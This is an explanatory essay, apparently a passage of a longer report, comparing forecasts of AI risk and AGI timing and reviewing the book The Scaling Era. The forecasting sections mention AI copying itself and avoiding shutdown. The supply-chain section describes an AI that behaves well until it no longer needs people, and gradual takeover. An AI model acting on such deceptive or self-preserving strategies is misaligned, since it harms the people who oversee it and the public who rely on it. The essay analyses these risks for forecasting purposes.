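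Many of the teams' arguments against extinction were about logistics. About two million people live in the Sahara, and uncontacted tribes alone number perhaps ten thousand, so an AI would have to hunt down people who pose no threat to it. Others replied that an AI might kill people as a side effect, for instance by changing the atmosphere to suit its machines, and that such a disaster would need to happen only once. The logistical argument is a good reason to think extinction much less likely than takeover, but not to think takeover unlikely, because an AI that had taken control could leave people in remote places alone.

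### Can timing explain the gap?

Superforecasters also expected AGI much later than Samotsvety did, which might explain why they worried less about this century. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports their median probabilities that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists: 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. Samotsvety's averages three months later, under its Turing-test definition, were 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

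Timing doesn't fully explain the gap in risk estimates, which remains when both groups assume that AGI arrives by the same date. The institute asked for such forecasts in a survey after the tournament, using the same economic definition of AGI as Samotsvety had used in 2022. Assuming AGI by 2070, the median superforecaster put human extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. Without that assumption, the same respondents had given extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.225% chance. Assuming earlier AGI therefore raised their estimate for 2100 about fourfold, but it was still far below Samotsvety's 38%, and below the 23% given by the five less EA-involved members.

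In the survey, superforecasters gave this kind of AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Samotsvety published no figure for 2070, but a straight line between its 2022 forecasts gives about 52%, four times as much. Given AGI by 2070, Samotsvety's risk estimate was 13 times the superforecasters' figure for 2200 and 38 times their figure for 2100. On this rough breakdown, most of the gap comes from disagreement about what AGI would do rather than when it will arrive.

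Some of that difference is again due to wording. Samotsvety's 38% includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, and it has no end date. The survey asked only about extinction, though apparently from any cause. Its answers are also hard to reconcile with the tournament's. The survey gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, while the tournament gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm it by 2050, which is odd unless he would do so long before AI transformed the economy. The apparent agreement about 2100 may therefore depend on the choice of question.

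### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tested whether discussion would bring the two sides together. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The sceptics' median forecast of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was initially 0.10%, and the concerned group's was 25%. After eight weeks the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said the arguments were not what had changed their minds.

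Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain this disagreement. The two groups also gave similar probabilities (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group) that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed about how quickly such AI would take over the running of the world. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

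The period a forecast covers does matter, unlike the timing of AGI. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Many sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which less intelligent species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps. In the discussion of the study, one reader considered this distrust sensible, because a long argument that fails to move a group of smart people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough. Another replied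 that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, while those who expect no break can just point to the past.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even learning whether such an event had happened would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

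The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the 0.12% and 20% are not estimates of what superforecasters and experts in general believe. The wider EA community and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project, suggested the concerned participants.

### How the tournament's AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results on four tests of AI:

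| Test | Superforecasters' probability for the actual result | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. Both overestimated how fast climate technology would advance. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue.

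*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier miss of this kind, in a contest that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Skilled forecasters from the prediction company Hypermind underestimated AI by the widest margin, and they still guessed too low in the second year, by which time machine learning researchers had improved. One counterexample is a separate survey for 2025, in which the pooled forecast was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

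The pattern has continued in 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, superforecasters' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a human expert 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours 6 minutes. By September, AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Todd reports that most of the institute's panellists had expected a far lower score.

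These misses are a good reason to discount the superforecasters' AGI dates, but a much weaker reason to discount their risk estimates. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction this century at 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI arrives by 2070, so correcting their timing would still leave them far from Samotsvety's estimate. Their broader assumption that the world changes slowly did badly on these tests and may deserve less weight. Yet mathematics scores can't show whether AI will seek power or whether people will be able to stop it.

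The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-term risks, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. This weakens the case for trusting a low estimate because of a forecaster's short-term record, and equally the case for trusting Samotsvety's 25% because of its success on INFER. The experts' greater accuracy on AI progress is also weak evidence for their higher risk estimates, since anyone who expected fast progress would have done well on all four tests.

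Newer surveys suggest that people can expect faster progress without becoming much more pessimistic. In spring 2026 the median superforecaster gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts surveyed in May and June put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of people at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The tournament's AI experts had said 5% and 12% in 2022, but they were a different group. An ensemble of four AI models now gives 6% and 12.3%, but such models learn from human writing, including arguments about AI risk, so their agreement with the more worried forecasters isn't independent evidence.

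The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) adds forecasts for two speeds of progress. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median expert puts it at 10%. The median superforecaster also gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave 62%.

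## The Scaling Era: interviews with the people who build AI

For *The Scaling Era*, Leech and Dwarkesh Patel drew on interviews with AI company insiders such as Dario Amodei (the head of Anthropic), Demis Hassabis (the head of Google DeepMind) and Ilya Sutskever (a co-founder of OpenAI). The title refers to the years in which such companies improved their models mainly by scaling, which means using larger models, more training data and more computation for training. Unlike these insiders, Samotsvety's members and the superforecasters mostly judge AI from outside the companies that make it.

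### How Patel and Leech made the book

The interviews come from Patel's podcast. They cover about eighteen guests and more than a hundred hours of conversation, according to *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence*, a review in the magazine Arena. Patel and Leech cut the transcripts into excerpts and grouped them under eight themes: scaling, evals (tests of what models can do), internals (what happens inside a model), safety, inputs, impact, explosion (AI speeding up its own development) and timelines. Each chapter has an introduction followed by about a dozen excerpts, with definitions in the margins. An appendix reprints "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that adding computation works better in the long run than building human ideas about thinking into machines.

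This arrangement makes it easy to compare answers, but it separates each answer from the conversation around it. The essayist Gwern Branwen explains in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* that the public episode of his interview was a re-enactment, because he didn't want audio or video of himself published.

The book's material stops at November 2024. The digital edition came out on 25 March 2025, according to saahityaedams (2025) in *The Scaling Era Book Review*. The reviewer notes that the book leaves out DeepSeek and the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they appeared after it was written. Printed copies reached shops in October 2025, according to *Between Hype and History* in American Affairs, and the Portobello Bookshop listed the British hardback for 20 November. Goodreads gives 1 July for the hardcover, which was probably an earlier plan.

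Both magazines credit the book to "Dwarkesh Patel with Gavin Leech". NewSouth Books, an Australian distributor, lists Leech as editor, but Stripe Press's page for the book doesn't mention him. Leech had been the podcast's head of research. Arena's reviewer attributes the chapter introductions to both men.

The accounts also differ on which two interviews were new. The publisher's description lists Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, and Jared Kaplan, a physicist who co-founded Anthropic. Leech, in his Goodreads note on *The Scaling Era*, lists Cotra and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The publisher is probably right, because Patel also named Kaplan's interview as one of the two unreleased ones in *AMA*, an episode he recorded for the launch.

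### Why does scaling work?

Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind published "scaling laws", formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Amodei told Patel that "we still don't know" why they hold.

Kaplan offers a partial explanation based on data manifolds. In theory, text and images can vary in an enormous number of ways, but real examples lie close to a surface (the manifold) with far fewer dimensions. A bigger model can divide that surface into finer pieces and so approximate it more closely. In simple versions of this theory, the error *L* falls as a power of the number of parameters *N*, the adjustable numbers inside the model:

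$$L \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

The more dimensions the surface has, the smaller α is and the more slowly the error falls. This would explain why models get steadily better at prediction, but not which abilities they gain at which size.

Sutskever discusses how prediction could lead to reasoning. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). According to one Goodreads reader's summary, Sutskever thinks a model can only do this well by learning about the world that produced the text. To predict the next word of a book review, for instance, it would have to simulate the reviewer's thoughts. The argument is more convincing for a perfect predictor than for a real one. A real model can reduce its error a lot by learning grammar and stock phrases, so only tests can show how much else it has learned.

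The guests' confidence therefore rested more on a trend than on a theory. That is a reasonable basis for a forecast, since extending trends worked at least as well as individual judgment in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. But without a theory, nobody could predict where the trend would stop.

### Safety and the supply-chain objection

The guests disagree about safety more than about scaling. Some think current methods are adequate, while others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect catastrophe. Part of the difficulty is that companies have people rate a model's answers, then train it to give answers they would rate highly. This changes what the model does without showing why. Researchers are trying to look inside models, but one Goodreads reader came away from the book comparing this to brain scans, which are incomplete and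 which doctors only partly understand.

Patel raised an objection with Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, asking whether people could stop rogue AI systems by disrupting the complex global supply chains the systems would initially depend on.

The AI's initial dependence on people would protect them only if they recognised the danger while it still needed them, and then agreed to cut off chips or electricity that their own economies also used. An AI capable of planning would have a reason to behave well until it no longer needed them. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a single system could take over suddenly, but a weaker reason to doubt a gradual takeover, in which companies and governments willingly hand over more and more of their work.

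Shulman and Cotra both had ties to Open Philanthropy, and the Goodreads reader who mentioned brain scans was also surprised by how often the foundation came up. Open Philanthropy also funded the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study and suggested some of the worried participants. So if the book's guests and the study's worried group agree, their views aren't independent evidence.

### AGI dates from 2025 to 2040

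The last and shortest chapter collects the guests' predictions of when AGI will arrive, which range from 2025 to 2040. Some guests declined to answer. A footnote to the chapter's title warns that each guest uses a different definition of AGI, so the dates aren't directly comparable, though American Affairs' reviewer calls this an "apples-to-apples comparison".

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reported more recent forecasts by Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2026. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation, however, is 2040. Two people who shared his views could therefore give very different dates for AGI, depending on which of these milestones they took it to mean.

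The 2025 date has passed without AI transforming the economy, but it's hard to call the forecast wrong without that guest's definition. Even the latest date in the guests' range is slightly earlier than the average 50% date that Samotsvety's forecasters gave in 2023.

Around the book's release, Patel himself gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to Limitless Podcast, but by November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

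### Kaplan's estimate of the computation AGI needs

In one of the book's most specific forecasts, Kaplan thought AGI would need a training run of 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and that companies would reach that scale by 2030. He also gave a 10–30% chance that he was "just kind of nuts".

Arena's reviewer put the largest runs of the time at about 10²⁵ operations, so training would have to grow by a factor of 10,000 to reach the bottom of Kaplan's range and 100,000 to reach the top. The 10²⁵ figure was already out of date when the review appeared. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶. It also estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the number of years needed to get from $C_0$ operations to $C_1$ is

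$$t = \frac{\ln(C_1/C_0)}{\ln 5}$$

| Starting point | Growth needed | Date at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵, at the book's cutoff | 10,000 to 100,000 times | mid-2030 to early 2032 |
| 5 × 10²⁶, Grok 4 | 200 to 2,000 times | late 2028 to spring 2030 |
| 10²⁶, the most that most of 2026's Claude models used | 1,000 to 10,000 times | early 2031 to late 2032 |

The last row uses a statement by Anthropic, which backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic said that most of its leading models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including the training that follows the initial phase. Vladimir Nesov replied that this covers only most of the Claude models released this year, so the very largest may have used more.

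Data centres offer another check on Kaplan's range. Jaeho Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin will be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the site could do about 4.5 × 10²⁷ a month. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. A nine-month run at the site would reach about 4 × 10²⁸ operations. The bottom of Kaplan's range is 2.5 times that, and the top is 25 times.

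Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the largest sites grow equally fast, a training run of 10²⁹ operations should be possible by 2030, but one of 10³⁰ probably won't be unless companies spread it over several sites. Companies may instead use their chips for other things. Leech said in February 2026 that current models had smaller initial training runs than some earlier ones, such as GPT-4.5.

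Kaplan's date looks possible for the low end of his range. His estimate of how much computation AGI needs looks more doubtful, because some of the Claude models trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer were among the most capable of their time. If models keep improving this much without far larger runs, AGI may need much less than 10²⁹ operations. But AGI hasn't arrived, and closing the remaining gaps could still require very large runs.

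### What reviewers criticised

Many of the guests run or work for AI companies, so they benefit if others believe that AI will be powerful. American Affairs' reviewer calls the book "a community talking to itself", but argues that mere hype would have produced more agreement. That argument isn't very strong, since people who disagree about dates can all still benefit from AI seeming important. Better evidence against hype is that some guests had less to gain, such as the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects bottlenecks to prevent explosive growth.

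Patel has never worked for an AI company, which the reviewer counts in his favour. But in the launch episode he told Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, two Anthropic researchers who appear in the book, that the podcast's output came from them and a few others "feeding me ideas".

In Pathways to Progress' *What a Single AI Benchmark Result Actually Costs*, a February 2026 question-and-answer session, Leech said that one purpose of the book was to suggest taking AI companies largely at their word. He also said that people shouldn't automatically defer to the companies' leaders, who have strong incentives and have been wrong before. These statements are consistent if the first is about what companies are trying to build and the second is about what they have achieved. An interview is fairly good evidence of a person's aims but much poorer evidence that they are achievable.

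The choice of guests is a more serious problem. The book has no interview with Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers large language models a dead end, or with Gary Marcus, who has long argued that scaling will hit fundamental limits. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning test, is the main dissenter. Patel has since interviewed Sutton, who was more cautious about scaling than readers of "The Bitter Lesson" might expect. Including more skeptics would probably have widened the range of 2025 to 2040.

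American Affairs' reviewer also found little in the book for policymakers, and no debate about export controls or whether federal law should override state AI laws. Leech called the phrase "oral history" in the subtitle a "protective amulet", an admission of the book's modesty. That is a fair answer to complaints that the book is incomplete, but less so to complaints that it is unbalanced, since he also calls the book the best introduction to the subject.

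Leech answered several other reviews in his Goodreads note. The *New Yorker* had praised Patel for asking researchers questions that nobody else would know to ask. The *Wall Street Journal*'s reviewer objected to describing brains in bits and operations per second, saying these measures don't apply to them. Leech replied sarcastically that he had just learned that computational neuroscience was a fake field, or that the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle was false. This principle holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. If it's true, some number of operations would be enough to simulate a brain, but the principle doesn't establish that number or whether it's a good guide to how much computation AGI needs.

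*AI Policy Bulletin*'s reviewer complained that the book doesn't define its terms. Leech responded, correctly, that it has 140 definitions and that the same reviewer had praised the glossary. Several Goodreads readers still found the book hard to follow without some background.

### Did AI complete half of Google's code?

Mindaugas Mozūras, a Goodreads reviewer, accused the book of exaggeration for claiming that language models complete "50 percent of code characters" at Google. Google reported in the same sentence as the 50% figure that engineers accepted 37% of the suggestions. Leech took Mozūras to mean that only 37% of the 50%, or about 18%, ended up in the code.

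Google's definition of the measure settles this in Leech's favour:

$$\text{AI share} = \frac{\text{accepted AI characters}}{\text{accepted AI characters} + \text{characters typed by hand}}$$

If an engineer types 1,000 characters and accepts another 1,000 from the AI, the AI's share is 50%, however many suggestions she rejected. Multiplying that share by 37% would remove the rejected suggestions a second time.

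But the measure leaves out text that engineers copy and paste, so it isn't the share of all new code. Leech's paraphrase, that models were "writing 50% of new Google code", is slightly overstated. The book's sentence is closer to the definition, though it would have been clearer with the 37% and an explanation.

### Leech's views in February 2026

Leech told Pathways to Progress that when someone claims an AI is superhuman at a task, people should ask whether software can reliably check the result. If it can, a company can run thousands of copies of a model on one problem, stop the weaker attempts and copy the most promising ones. Mathematics has proof checkers, and programming has imperfect automated tests. Nobody has a comparable test for a great poem or a new physical theory, so he thought claims of superhuman ability in those areas deserved more scepticism.

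Progress in mathematics has since supported him. In September, Patel (2026) described an "explosion of maths progress" in *Noam Brown*. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, followed a day later.

Protein design is a harder case for Leech's rule. In November, OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins that its general-purpose GPT-6 models had helped design. About 11% bound to their targets. Researchers still need an experiment, rather than software, to settle whether a new protein will bind. Even an 11% success rate is useful when there are many candidates to test. His question is still a good guide to what evidence to ask for, but the check doesn't have to be software.

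He also doubted Amodei's suggestion that a "Nobel-level" model might arrive within twelve months. He found the claim vague and thought it ignored the cost. He had heard that one OpenAI physics result took about $250,000 of computation, and said that OpenAI had reportedly spent about $3 million on one run of ARC-AGI, or roughly $3,000 per puzzle. He conceded that a company willing to spend $100 million might achieve something impressive.

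In mathematics, his doubt looks mistaken before the twelve months are up, because AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October. But there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the prize's scientific fields depend more on experiments. The cost objection is also weakening. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

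Leech's best guess was that AI would heavily automate software engineering within three years, but not most other professions. Programmers, unlike most other workers, already keep most of the information they need in digital form. The evidence so far supports him. Stewart reports sharply rising spending on coding agents inside OpenAI. Patel, despite expecting superintelligence by 2030, argues that models still lack basic learning abilities and can't automate all white-collar work.

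The forecast runs until February 2029. Leech said the main way it could fail is if skill at writing software is enough to automate AI research, because the resulting systems might then quickly learn other jobs. He didn't know whether it would be enough. Lifland's group is more confident, giving roughly even odds that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Finally, Leech gave a 15% chance that the AI bubble would pop within eighteen months, by August 2027. He thought several years of disappointing models could destroy investors' confidence and delay progress by perhaps five or six years, but he expected the technology to survive, as it did after the dot-com crash. His explanation doesn't fit the deadline very well, because several years of disappointment can't happen in eighteen months unless they had already begun.

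Nearly ten months later there is no sign of a pop. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, and Patel (2026), in *Dylan Patel*, expects the total to pass $10 trillion by the end of the decade. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did not disappoint either, setting a record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities in November. If the 15% risk was spread evenly over the eighteen months, about 7% remains. But Leech didn't define a pop, so it would be hard to say whether a large fall in share prices counted if spending held up.
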